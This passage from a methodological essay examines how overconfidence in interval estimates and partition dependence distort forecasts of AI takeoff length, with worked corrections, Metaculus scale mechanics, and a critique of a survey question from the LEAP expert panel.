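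Other researchers got similar results even when they made the task easier. Brown (1973) gave 31 people historical data with each question, such as eight years of quarterly consumer prices for a question about future prices. On 11 of the 14 questions, the true answer lay between the lowest and highest values in the data, yet 42% of the true answers fell outside the participants' 98% ranges. Hession and McCarthy (1974) told 37 graduate students to check that the range between their quartiles held half of the probability. Most of those who then adjusted their range made it narrower.

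Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, asked people for ranges on questions such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight. They traced a little of the overconfidence to inconsistent widths, since a person loses more correct answers by making some ranges too narrow than they gain by making others too wide. Most of it came from ranges that were generally too narrow, sometimes only 40% as wide as they should have been. Under a bell curve, a 90% interval at 40% of its proper width contains the answer 49% of the time, close to the rate in many of these experiments.

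Expertise seems to do little to reduce overconfidence. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates: What does expertise buy you?*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv asked IT professionals and students at a university the same questions about the IT industry and that university. On their own subject, people gave ranges that were centred closer to the truth but also narrower. These effects cancelled out, so experts and novices were about equally overconfident. *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) covers the largest collection of professional judgments, with 6,761 forecasts by 526 experts in 49 studies, all about quantities in the experts' own fields. The true values fall disproportionately often in the lowest and highest percentiles of the experts' distributions.

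### Why people draw the ranges too narrow

Anchoring is one explanation for intervals that are too narrow. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from a best guess and move outwards to set the limits, but stop too soon. If so, people asked for the probability of a given value should make the opposite error, because they would start from 50% and stay too close to it. Lichtenstein and colleagues report that Tversky and Kahneman found this pattern, but that Pitz (1974) found overconfidence with both kinds of question. Anchoring also fits badly with Selvidge (1975), in which people who gave their median and quartiles before their extreme percentiles had 8% of correct answers fall outside the extremes, against 16% for those who gave the extremes first. If a best guess made people set limits too close to it, giving it first should have increased that percentage.

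A second explanation is that people consult too few cases from memory. Suppose a forecaster recalls n comparable cases, drawn at random, and gives the smallest and largest as the range. A new case is equally likely to take any place in the order of all n + 1, so it falls inside the range with probability

(n − 1) / (n + 1).

If a forecaster remembers three cases, the range from the lowest to the highest will contain the answer half the time. They would need nineteen cases for the range to contain it 90% of the time, and few people could list nineteen cases comparable to an AI takeoff.

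The evidence for this account is fairly good. Soll and Klayman modestly reduced overconfidence by asking for the low and high limits separately, which makes people search their memory twice (described in Haran, Moore and Morewedge, 2010, *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*). Pitz found that people's ranges improved on subjects they knew more about. Ranges that should have contained the true value 33% of the time did so 23% of the time for the populations of countries, 27% for the heights of well-known buildings and 47% for the ages of famous people. But on this account, McKenzie and colleagues' experts should also have been better calibrated, because they remembered more cases, and they were not.

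The experts' results fit better with a third explanation, that people prefer an informative answer to a safe one. A forecaster who says that the takeoff will last between a day and a thousand years will probably be right, but is unlikely to be consulted again. On this view, experts use their extra knowledge to sound precise. But if forecasters were choosing to give narrow intervals, we would expect rewards for accuracy to change that choice, and Pickhardt and Wallace (1974) found that course credit and feedback from a scoring rule made no difference to the number of surprises.

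Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, offer an explanation that bears more directly on takeoff forecasts. They distinguish randomness in the world from the forecaster's own ignorance. In three experiments, they asked participants to give probability distributions for quantities such as the commuting time of a randomly chosen full-time worker in Philadelphia. The participants' distributions were about as spread out as the real ones. Because the participants did not know the real distributions, theirs should have been wider to allow for being in the wrong place. They knew that they were ignorant but did not know how to widen their distributions to reflect it.

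This also helps explain an odd result in Moore, Carter and Yang's *Wide of the mark* (2015). When people predicted the results of chance devices, such as a ball bouncing down through rows of pegs, their distributions were wider than the true ones but still too narrow given how inaccurate their predictions were.

Almost all of the uncertainty about a takeoff comes from ignorance. A forecaster might have a careful model in which a takeoff lasts between one and five years, depending on computing supply and research productivity, and report that range as their forecast. The forecast would then leave out the chance that the model is wrong, which accounts for much of the probability of a three-week takeoff.

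### Asking for quantiles and asking for probabilities

A questioner can fix the probability and ask for the value ("for what length is there a 5% chance that the takeoff is shorter?") or fix the value and ask for the probability ("what is the chance that it lasts under six months?"). The two answers should agree, but often they don't. Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards (1975) tried both methods on 20 quantities. When people gave values for fixed probabilities, 34% of the true values fell outside the 98% range, compared with 5% when they gave probabilities for fixed values. Each group had only seven to nine people, but Pitz found a difference in the same direction with 44 students. Among weather forecasters, however, the five who set their own ranges were better calibrated than the four who assigned probabilities to fixed ranges.

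Haran and colleagues extended the probability question to cover every possible outcome. The forecaster sees the whole scale divided into intervals and gives each a probability, with the total fixed at 100%. In their first experiment, 103 people forecast the high temperature in Pittsburgh a month ahead. Ordinary 90% intervals contained the actual temperature 74% of the time, while 90% intervals calculated from the full set of probabilities contained it 88% of the time. In a second experiment, on Washington's temperature, the figures were 29% and 74%. The full-interval method did better in both, but its 74% in the second was still well short of 90%.

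Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, doubt that filling in a full probability distribution makes people less sure of their beliefs. Some people may put a few per cent in every box because they think the form requires it, even if they consider some of the outcomes impossible, which would widen the calculated interval without reducing their confidence. Hu and Simmons ran ten preregistered experiments in which people made predictions, such as how many points a football team would score, and some of them then filled in a full distribution. They then measured everyone's confidence in the same way, using ratings, stated likelihoods and, in one study, small bets. Filling in the distribution usually made people more confident in their first guess.

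The width of a person's interval had almost no correlation with whether they would bet on their prediction (−0.05 for intervals they gave directly, −0.11 for intervals calculated from the full distribution). Plain confidence ratings had a stronger correlation, at 0.28.

Whether the extra width reflects belief or form-filling may not matter to someone who only wants 90% intervals that hold 90% of the time, but it matters a lot to someone who wants the probability of a takeoff in under one month. Forecasters who are just filling in the form put probability wherever the question-writer has drawn a box, so their answer depends on how the scale is divided. In Haran and colleagues' second experiment, changing the scale and the number of intervals changed the width of the resulting confidence intervals.

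The strongest evidence for quantile questions concerns a different strength, their ability to identify good forecasters. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, had 1,147 people forecast quantities such as the dollar–ruble exchange rate, either by giving five quantiles (5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%) or by dividing 100% among five ranges. The correlation between people's accuracy in the first and fifth surveys was 0.58 when they answered in quantiles and 0.26 when they answered in probabilities. Accuracy in the second, third and fourth surveys explained 66% of the variation in the quantile scores and 17% in the probability scores.

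In Zhu and colleagues' simulations, the probability format was weak partly when the outcome was far from what one would expect. Only poor forecasters who had bet heavily on an extreme range could then get a perfect score, so lucky forecasters looked skilled. Quantile questions also had problems. The preprint of *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* reports more errors and signs of confusion in that format, and some people gave quantiles that were out of order. These findings don't show whether the 5th percentiles were in the right place, because a forecaster can be reliably better than others and still draw every range too narrowly.

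### Weighting experts by their record

Another remedy is to ask experts for ranges on questions with known answers and to give more weight to those whose ranges hold. Roger Cooke's classical model does this. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for a set of calibration questions from their own field, usually about ten, whose true values the organisers know or will soon learn. The percentiles cut the scale into four parts, which should catch 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. If s₁ to s₄ are the shares they really catch, p₁ to p₄ the shares they should, and n the number of questions, the model computes

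D = 2n Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ).

The expert's statistical accuracy is the probability that a calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance, calculated from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

Two hypothetical experts each answer ten questions. For the first, one true value falls below the 5th percentile, four fall between the 5th percentile and the median, five between the median and the 95th percentile, and none above that. D is about 1.5 and the score is 0.68. For the second, the counts are three, two, three and two, so half of the true values fall outside the 90% intervals. D is about 10.6 and the score is 0.014. The model multiplies this score by an informativeness score, which is higher for narrower distributions, and uses the product as the expert's weight in an average of all the experts' distributions. Informativeness varies much less between experts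 than the first score does, so the second expert gets roughly a fiftieth of the first one's weight unless the second expert's ranges are extremely narrow.

Nane and Cooke explain why they don't simply use the Brier score with an example of two people forecasting rain on 1,000 days. Whatever probability the first person gives, it rains on that percentage of the days. When the second person gives a probability from 5% to 45%, it rains on 1% of the days, and when they give 55% or more, it rains on 99%. The second person gets the better Brier score (0.18 against 0.34), despite giving badly wrong probabilities, because they separate dry days from wet ones so well.

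Cooke's method takes influence away from the most overprecise experts but does not widen anyone's range. With ten calibration questions, an average of only 0.5 true values should fall below a calibrated expert's 5th percentile, so the test can catch only gross errors there and cannot check the 1st percentile. The method also cannot correct errors that the experts share. For 18 of the 20 experts on a 2018 ice-sheet panel, the true answer to one calibration question fell at or above their 95th percentile. Across that panel, differences between questions explained 55% of the variation in where the true values fell in the experts' distributions, and differences between experts explained under 2%.

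### Widening a takeoff forecast

What overprecision could do to a takeoff forecast is easy to calculate. Take a forecaster with a median of 30 months and a 5th percentile of 6 months. A lognormal curve through those points has

σ = ln(30 / 6) / 1.645 ≈ 0.98,

and a 90% interval from 6 to 150 months. It puts Φ(ln(3 / 30) / 0.98), or about 1%, on a takeoff of under three months.

Suppose this person's "90%" intervals contain the true value only half the time. The range from 6 to 150 months is then a 50% interval, whose ends lie 0.674 standard deviations from the median instead of 1.645. So σ becomes ln(5) / 0.674, or about 2.39, and the probability of a takeoff under three months rises to about 17%. The table repeats the calculation for hit rates from the experiments above.

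| How often "90%" intervals hold the truth | Under 6 months | Under 3 months | Under 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (calibrated) | 5% | 0.9% | 0.03% |
| 88% (full-interval method, Haran and colleagues, Pittsburgh) | 6% | 1.3% | 0.05% |
| 74% (ordinary intervals, same experiment) | 13% | 5% | 0.9% |
| 50% (typical of quiz experiments) | 25% | 17% | 8% |
| 29% (ordinary intervals, Washington) | 35% | 30% | 22% |

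The correction is larger for more extreme outcomes. At a 50% hit rate, it multiplies the six-month probability by five, the three-month probability by about eighteen and the one-month probability by roughly 300. It also raises the chance of a takeoff longer than fifty years from 0.1% to about 10%.

In *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), the statistician Andrew Gelman suggests that forecasters make a habit of widening their ranges. The forecaster makes a guess, sets rough limits without worrying about the percentage they cover, and assumes that they contain the true value a third of the time, as Alpert and Raiffa's quartile ranges did. Stretching the range by half on a log scale then gives a 50% interval, and tripling that gives a 95% one. Gelman worries that this could widen some ranges twice, because people who know that ranges tend to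 be too narrow may have already widened theirs, and nobody else can see whether they did. The psychologist Jon Baron replied that no mathematical fix would work consistently, because the problem is psychological.

### How far to trust the widened figure

The 17% assumes that the misses split evenly between the two ends, but a hit rate of 50% determines only their total. If the median is right, the share of takeoffs shorter than six months could be anything from 0% to 50%. In real forecasts, the error can be mostly at one end. Staël von Holstein (1971) collected 1,269 forecasts of temperature and rainfall from 28 people. A quarter of the outcomes fell in the low range that should have held 7% of them, and a quarter fell in the high range that should have held 21%.

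The bell curve is also a weak assumption, and its error probably runs in the opposite direction. Before training, 33% of the true values fell between the quartiles given by Alpert and Raiffa's students. A bell curve widened just enough to match that figure predicts that 14% of the true values will fall outside the 1st and 99th percentiles, but 39% did. Selvidge's participants gave quartile ranges that were slightly too wide (56% inside), yet 10% of the answers fell outside their 98% ranges, so no single stretching factor can correct both the middle and the ends of their forecasts.

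Quiz-takers may not be a good model for people who forecast for a hobby or a living. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people over three years. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by only 3 percentage points, and by 1 point among people who had both about an hour of training and a team to work with. If the takeoff forecaster's 90% intervals were too confident by only 3 points, the chance of a takeoff under three months would rise from 0.9% to about 1.5%.

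Both 1.5% and 17% have evidence behind them. The tournament participants resembled Metaculus users much more than the 1969 Harvard students did, but they gave probabilities for listed outcomes, which tends to produce less overconfidence than asking for ranges. They also had regular feedback. The political experts in Philip Tetlock's earlier long-term study had neither timely feedback nor practice with probabilities, and they stayed overconfident. Lichtenstein and colleagues report that people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Takeoff length is a hard question with no feedback, which is a reason to use a figure well above 1.5%, though the evidence doesn't establish 17% as the right figure.

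Experienced forecasters can also be underconfident. Murphy and Winkler asked weather forecasters for ranges that should have missed the next day's high temperature 25% of the time. Across 432 forecasts, the ranges missed 21% of the time, so they were slightly too wide. Applying the same correction to the takeoff forecaster would cut the chance of a takeoff under three months to about 0.5%. But the weather forecasters made this kind of forecast every day and learned the result the next day, and no takeoff forecaster has had that experience.

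Even a sound correction for one person would be wrong for a crowd, because pooling people who disagree already widens the combined curve. The July 2025 Metaculus forecast had a σ of about 1.99, twice that of the forecaster in the example, and gave about a 12% chance of a takeoff under three months. Stretching that curve by the factor for individual quiz-takers would correct for the same narrowness twice.

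## How answer categories change the probability

A forecast can also depend on how the question-writer divides the scale. Suppose one survey divides takeoff lengths into under six months, six months to five years, and longer, while another uses ten intervals, one of which is "under six months". The probability of a takeoff in under six months should be the same in both surveys. But in experiments on other subjects, people usually judge an event less likely when the alternatives are split into more categories. Psychologists call this partition dependence.

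### Starting from equal shares

Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, explain the effect by people's bias towards the "ignorance prior", which gives every possibility the same probability. The wording of a question affects how many possibilities people consider, which changes this prior. For example, asking whether Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week suggests two possibilities, yes and no, so the ignorance prior is 1/2. Asking how likely it is that the hottest day next week will be Sunday describes the same event but suggests seven possibilities, so the prior is 1/7.

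Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, tabulate the original results. In one study, 94 people judged the weather question and similar ones about a college lacrosse title and the best-performing stock in the Dow Jones index. Of those given the list wording ("the hottest day will be Sunday"), 49% answered with the probability each listed option would have if all were equally likely, such as 1/7. Only 19% of those given the yes/no wording did so.

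To check that list wording doesn't simply make any event sound less likely, Fox and Rottenstreich asked 42 people how likely it was that next week's hottest day would fall on a weekday. For this question, the list wording gives the higher prior, 71%, because five of the seven days are weekdays. People who got the list wording answered 72% on average, and the others answered 61%.

The effect also appeared when people had some evidence. In another study, 73 people read part of a recommendation letter for a job applicant and judged her chance of getting an offer. The median was 40% with the yes/no wording and 23% with wording that drew attention to the other applicants. In a final study, people chose between a sure payment and a larger one they would receive only if General Motors had the day's best-performing share. The gamble was chosen by 23% of people with the yes/no wording and 11% with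 the list wording.

Fox and Clemen's *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005) reports five studies of the procedure that professional analysts use, in which an expert gives a probability for each of a set of categories. Partition dependence appeared both for separate events and for continuous quantities, such as the length of a takeoff. Earlier researchers had suggested that the effect occurs because naming an event brings it to mind more easily, because people are unsure what a vague category covers, or because they try to give the answer the questioner seems to want. Fox and Clemen found that these explanations could not fully account for it.

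### A larger test

Ding and Feldman repeated four of Fox and Rottenstreich's studies with 603 Americans. Each participant answered all the questions in the same wording, either yes/no or list.

| Event | Equal share (yes/no wording) | Median answer (yes/no wording) | Equal share (list wording) | Median answer (list wording) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is next week's hottest day | 50% | 24% | 14% | 15% |
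| Michigan wins the title in a seven-team lacrosse league | 50% | 20% | 14% | 15% |
| IBM rises more than any other Dow Jones share | 50% | 10% | 3% | 5% |
| Next week's hottest day is a weekday | 50% | 60% | 71% | 71% |
| A job applicant gets an offer | 50% | 70% | 10% | 50% |

All five medians moved in the predicted direction, but the IBM difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The gamble, now on IBM, showed no effect, with 21% taking it under the yes/no wording and 24% under the list wording. Ding and Feldman compared eleven effect sizes with the originals and classed one as consistent, seven as smaller and three as showing no effect. They call the replication mostly successful, while FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in a database of replications, lists the outcome as "mixed".

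The effect may be weaker partly because many people thought of the list unprompted. With the yes/no wording, 34% of participants still gave an answer within five points of 1/7 for Sunday, and 41% gave one within five points of 1/30 for IBM. Possible takeoff lengths have no familiar division like the seven days of the week, so forecasters have little to rely on except the categories in front of them. I therefore expect the effect on takeoff questions to be closer to the larger estimates.

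The failed gamble is harder to interpret. A reviewer whose comments appear with Espinosa (2025), *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing*, took it as a sign that partitioning affects choices less than it affects stated probabilities. Evidence from markets suggests otherwise. Ulrich Sonnemann, Colin Camerer and colleagues found partition dependence in a laboratory market and in a market on basketball and football results that ran for several weeks. They also examined racing bets from 1992 to 2001, covering 6.3 million starts. According to Caltech, where Camerer works, bettors overrated long shots more when fewer horses were running. Each result could have another explanation, but together they make it unlikely that betting money removes the effect.

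### Who is less affected

Fox and Clemen found that the bias shrinks as people know more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it. Suleymanov (2025), in *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting*, lists studies that found it among lawyers, doctors, car mechanics, restaurant managers and professional forecasters. Options traders chose consistently between gambles with known odds but showed partition dependence when the odds were unknown.

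*Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found the same bias in two studies that let people express their uncertainty by giving a lower and an upper probability instead of a single figure.

AI researchers know a lot that bears on a takeoff, such as how quickly algorithms improve. But they have never seen one, and knowing about AI is not the same as knowing how long takeoffs last. Fox and Clemen found that answer categories influence knowledgeable people less, but AI researchers' knowledge probably protects them only weakly here.

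### How far a tail probability can move

A simple formula shows why the effect matters most for small probabilities. With K categories,

judged probability = w × belief + (1 − w) / K,

where belief is the probability the person would give if the categories had no influence, and w, between 0 and 1, is the weight on that belief. The rest of the weight goes to the ignorance prior. Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, proposed a model of this form and reported experiments that support it.

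If a forecaster believes there is a 2% chance of a takeoff in under six months and w is 0.7, they report 0.014 + 0.1, or about 11%, with three categories. With ten categories, they report 0.014 + 0.03, or about 4%. The survey designer can also raise the figure by dividing the fast end more finely. If three of five categories cover takeoffs under six months, each gets 6 percentage points from the ignorance prior, which brings the reported total for the same 2% belief to about 19%.

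In the linear formula, even an event the forecaster considers impossible gets 10% when there are three categories. Suleymanov's model has no such floor. It raises each belief to a power λ and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%:

judged probability = belief^λ / (sum of belief^λ over all the categories).

When λ is 1, the categories have no effect, and when λ is 0, every category gets an equal share. Suleymanov estimated λ from an experiment in which Benjamin and co-authors asked people for the probabilities of different numbers of heads in ten coin tosses. The best single value was 0.69 for 308 Berkeley students and 0.23 for 104 customers at a Pittsburgh food court, whose answers were much closer to equal shares.

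The table compares the formulas, with w at 0.7, λ at 0.69 and the remaining belief spread evenly over the other categories.

| Belief | Linear, 3 categories | Power, 3 categories | Linear, 10 categories | Power, 10 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24% | 24% | 17% | 16% |
| 2% | 11% | 5% | 4% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.7% | 3% | 0.4% |

The formulas agree for a 20% belief, where most experiments are done, but differ about fifteenfold for a 0.1% belief with three categories. Neither is reliable for beliefs that small. The power formula typically misses the students' answers to yes/no questions by nearly 3 percentage points, which is larger than a 2% belief itself.

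The strength of the pull also changes with the categories. When the choices were four heads or fewer, exactly five, and six or more, the Berkeley students gave each about a third, although the true probabilities are 38%, 25% and 38%. With five categories they exaggerated the differences instead, and the best-fitting λ was 2.17. So a value of w or λ from one survey may be badly wrong for another, and 0.7 is only an illustration for takeoff questions.

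### Correcting for the categories

Clemen and Ulu proposed a correction that relies on a property they call interior additivity. Suppose a forecaster answers a series of yes/no questions about takeoff length. Each has two categories, so under the linear formula each answer contains the same unwanted amount, (1 − w)/2. Subtracting one answer from another removes it. If A is a takeoff of under six months and B is one of six months to five years, then

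judged(A or B) − judged(B) = w × belief(A).

The difference is the same for any event B that doesn't overlap with A, as long as A and B together don't cover every possibility. "Interior" refers to this restriction to events that are neither impossible nor certain.

The remaining step is to find w. Suppose the forecaster believes there is a 2% chance of a takeoff under six months, a 58% chance of one between six months and five years, and a 40% chance of one over five years. If w is 0.7, the answers to separate yes/no questions are 16.4%, 55.6% and 43%, which add up to 115%. For three such questions, the formula gives w as 3 minus twice the total, or 0.7. Subtracting 15 percentage points from the first answer and dividing by 0.7 recovers the 2%.

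Suleymanov cites a 1974 experiment by Teigen in which people gave totals above 100% when nobody told them to make the probabilities add up. However, ordinary rounding can keep the correction from recovering a probability as small as 2%. If the forecaster rounds the answers to 15%, 55% and 45%, the corrected probability of a takeoff under six months is zero. If the last answer is 40% instead, the corrected figure is about 6%.

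Clemen and Ulu call their evidence for the method preliminary. Duke University's *Robert T. Clemen* page lists a later article, from 2016, on estimating and correcting the bias in surveys that people complete online or in a workbook, without an interviewer. For a tail probability, a more dependable precaution is to give randomly chosen halves of the panel different categories. The gap between their answers shows how much the categories matter, though not which answer is right.

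### Three scenarios for 2030

These problems also arise in a serious survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel began in June 2025 and has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. One early question described three scenarios for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2030.

In the "slow" scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It can also write a three-minute song as good as a record label's, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, shortens years of research to days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer by itself. A "moderate" scenario lies between them. On average, experts gave "rapid" 23% and "slow" 28%, which leaves about 49% for "moderate".

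With three categories, the ignorance prior is 33%, so some of the 23% may come from the question's format. The linear formula implies an underlying figure of about 19% if w is 0.7 and 7.5% if w is 0.4. These corrections are rough, but they show that the answer is compatible with quite different beliefs.

A critic objected in November 2025 that the "slow" scenario already assumed a great deal of progress and that the question had no option for less. Putting it at the bottom of the scale might lead people to treat that much progress as the minimum. The critic gave the scenario less than a 0.1% chance by 2030 and pointed out that Metaculus forecasters didn't expect a reliable general-purpose household robot until mid-2032.

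One of the report's authors replied that the question asked which scenario would best match reality, so "slow" included anything slower and "rapid" anything faster. The author thought panelists could understand this. Some people had made the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the "slow" scenario. Adding scenarios would also have made a long survey longer, and tired respondents give worse answers.

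The reply answers the logical objection, since the three options do cover every outcome under a best-match rule. But listing three options still suggests a probability of a third for each, and the reply doesn't address that psychological effect. With w at 0.7, adding a fourth option for slower progress would lower "rapid" by 2.5 points, to 20.5%. The author agreed that the results needed the words "best matching", since a 23% chance that "rapid" is the closest description is a weaker claim than a 23% chance that everything in it comes true.

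The claim that the "slow" scenario was too ambitious looks weaker for mathematics. In that scenario, AI rarely solves difficult problems, but in September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its systems had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the best known in mathematics (Freiberger, 2026, *Has AI cracked a $1m maths problem?*). The announcement is not evidence about whether the scenario was too ambitious on household robots.

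A second objection was more serious. The institute had presented the 23% as the average expert's probability of rapid progress, but the question had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. An expected share of votes is different from a probability, since an election forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may think that candidate is 90% likely to win.

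Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. The panelist's best answer under LEAP's squared-error scoring is the expected share, which is 0.1 × 85% + 0.9 × 10%, or 17.5%. Another panelist might be sure that the outcome will be ambiguous and that 17.5% of the panel will choose "rapid". Both give the same answer, although the second panelist thinks there is no chance that "rapid" will win the vote.

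Panelists may have missed the distinction. The question and its scenarios ran to three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster admitted to answering with a plain probability. The 23% therefore mixes answers to different questions, and nobody can tell how many panelists gave each kind.

The institute's researchers chose this wording because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, whereas a vote gives a definite number to score forecasts against. They also trusted the panel's judgment more than any one member's. A panelist who would call any future "rapid" can still make a useful forecast of what the others will say. The critics agreed that a scoreable question was valuable but also wanted a direct question about probability.

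The researchers corrected the report and its public summary to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". They maintained that the error had little effect on the main findings, which rest on many other questions. That is fair for the report as a whole, but the scenario question was one of only a few about the overall speed of AI progress.

One author also wrote that the question was not meant to capture extreme possibilities and that they personally wouldn't use it to inform their views about such possibilities. That is a strong reason not to treat the 23% as the probability of a very fast takeoff. The "rapid" scenario describes what AI can do by the end of 2030, not how long it takes to go from human level to far beyond it. Slow progress until 2035 followed by a three-week takeoff would therefore count as "slow".

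### The same event in different brackets

In July 2025, Manifold had two markets on the year in which AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, a famous mathematical problem with a $1 million reward. Their titles differed only in capitalization. *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* divided the years up to 2050 into five brackets of five or six years each, and its probability for 2025–2029 was 31%. *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* had a single bracket for 2030–2049 and wider brackets after that, and its probability for 2025–2029 was 55%.

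Two other differences between the markets make the gap more surprising, because both should have made 2025–2029 more likely in the narrow-bracket market. First, that market cancels all bets if AI has solved no problem by 2051, so its prices are conditional on a solution by then. On the same condition, the wide-bracket market's 55% becomes about 61%. Second, the narrow-bracket market accepts the date of a preprint, while the wide-bracket market uses the year a peer-reviewed paper appears, which is usually later.

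The brackets could explain why 2025–2029 was less likely in the narrow-bracket market. That market divided the years from 2030 to about 2050 into four of its five brackets, which together had 70% of the probability. The other market put those years in one bracket, which had 35%. However, 2025–2029 is one bracket of five in both markets, so the linear formula with equal shares predicts no gap for that period. The power formula predicts a gap because dividing the later years gives them more total weight. With the Berkeley students' λ of 0.69, it turns the wide-bracket market's 55% into a little over 50% under the narrow brackets, still far from the 31% in the narrow-bracket market.

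Noise could account for the rest. The markets had only 53 and 46 traders, using play money. Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?*, a yes/no market with 173 traders, stood at 31%. But a list of related questions on Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium* page, also from July 2025, shows a market with the same title at 50%. That may be a separate market or the same one on another day, but either way the price differed by 19 points with no change in the categories. The 24-point gap between the bracketed markets is only suggestive evidence of partition dependence. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement came within the first bracket, but both markets also require a peer-reviewed paper or a submission accepted by the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes. Even a solution that met those rules would not show why the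 prices differed.

Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) let forecasters answer a similar question by drawing a curve over dates instead of choosing between brackets. In August 2025, its 18 forecasters gave 26.8% to a solution before 2030. The question-writer had still created one category, because the scale began in 2030 and grouped all earlier dates together.

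## How ranges, scales and response formats change the probability

When forecasters draw a curve instead of assigning probabilities to brackets, someone still has to choose the scale's endpoints and spacing, and the website limits which curves it accepts. Survey designers similarly choose whether to ask for a percentage, a "1 in X" figure or a point on a slider. These choices can change a probability near 1% by a large factor, though they make little difference to one near 50%.

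### How Metaculus records a curve

For a question with a numerical answer, Metaculus shows a scale with a preset range, and the forecaster uses sliders to shape a probability curve over it. The curve is a weighted combination of up to five logistic distributions, which resemble bell curves but have thicker tails.

The site stores the result as 201 cumulative probabilities at evenly spaced points along the scale. Under Metaculus' rules for submitting forecasts by software, each must exceed the one before it by 0.005 to 20 percentage points. Over 200 steps, the minimum makes every forecaster spread 1% of their probability evenly over the whole range. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, this prevents the extreme penalties that its form of the log score would otherwise give.

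Either end of the range can be closed or open. A closed end allows no probability beyond it. At an open end, forecasters must place at least 0.1% of their probability past the edge and can place more. Metaculus records only the total probability beyond the edge, not how it is spread. If the outcome falls there, Metaculus scores the forecast the way it scores forecasts on yes/no questions.

### A range that began too late

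Metaculus question 28536, on the Millennium Prize Problems, is about when a solution will be published in a peer-reviewed journal, but its range starts in January 2030. In one snapshot of the forecast, 17 forecasters gave a median of December 2035 and an upper quartile of August 2045. Metaculus could show the lower quartile only as "before 1 January 2030", because 26.5% of the probability was below the range, with no breakdown by date.

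Readers could tell only that the forecast chance of a published solution by the end of 2026 was between 0% and 26.5%. A forecaster who expected a solution in mid-2026 and one who expected it in December 2029 could have entered the same curve and earned the same score. The missing detail now matters because the outcome will fall in the undivided pre-2030 range if a journal publishes OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution before 2030 and the solution meets the question's other conditions.

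When Metaculus introduced open-ended ranges in *Numerical question updates*, it expected date questions to have an open upper end often and an open lower end very rarely. Whoever sets a range is guessing which outcomes deserve detail, so a surprising outcome is likely to fall where the forecast has no detail. The takeoff questions avoid this problem because their ranges start at one day. If the range of question 9062 had started at one year, the forecast would have given only a single probability for all very fast takeoffs.

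### How the scale is spaced

Question 9062 runs from 0.033 months, or one day, to 600 months. On a linear axis each of the 200 steps would be three months wide. The 20-point cap would then stop anybody from giving more than 20% to a takeoff of between one day and three months. A lower end of one day makes sense only on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the calculations here assume one. Metaculus' conversion code then puts a takeoff of x months at the position

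u = ln(x / 0.033) / ln(600 / 0.033),

where 0 is the left end of the axis and 1 is the right end. One month sits at 0.35, six months at 0.53 and the crowd's July 2025 median at 0.69.

Takeoffs of under six months therefore fill 53% of the logarithmic axis but would fill only 1% of a linear one. A forecaster with no idea about takeoff speed might spread probability evenly, which would give a very fast takeoff a 53% chance on the logarithmic axis and a 1% chance on the linear one. If forecasters lean towards spreading probability evenly across a scale, as they do across answer categories, a logarithmic axis will lead them to predict faster takeoffs.

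The curve that forecasters see before they enter anything could have a similar effect. For an experiment in *Comparing input interfaces to elicit belief distributions*, Crosetto and de Haan (2022) built a copy of Metaculus' entry tool in which forecasters start from a bell-shaped curve. They left such a curve out of their own tool because they thought it gave people too much of a hint. A starting curve in the middle of question 9062's logarithmic axis would be centred on 4.4 months, while one in the middle of a linear axis would be centred on 25 years. Forecasters who moved the curve too little would therefore predict a much faster takeoff on the logarithmic axis.

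The minimum density also depends on the axis. On the logarithmic axis, 0.35 percentage points of the compulsory 1% fall between one day and one month. With the compulsory 0.1% below one day, the lowest probability anyone can record is about 0.45% for a takeoff of under a month and about 0.6% for one of under six months. A forecaster who thinks a takeoff of under a month has a one-in-a-million chance must therefore record at least about 1 in 220.

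### Where the 1.2% might come from

A lognormal curve through the July 2025 quartiles of question 9062 put 0.03% on a takeoff of under a day, while the crowd gave 1.2%. Part of this gap comes from the choice of curve. Metaculus forecasters build their curves from logistic pieces, so a fairer comparison is a logistic curve drawn over the logarithm of the months. With median m and quartiles q₁ and q₃, it gives

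P(T < t) = 1 / (1 + (m / t)^(1/s)), with s = ln(q₃ / q₁) / (2 ln 3).

The July quartiles give an s of about 1.22.

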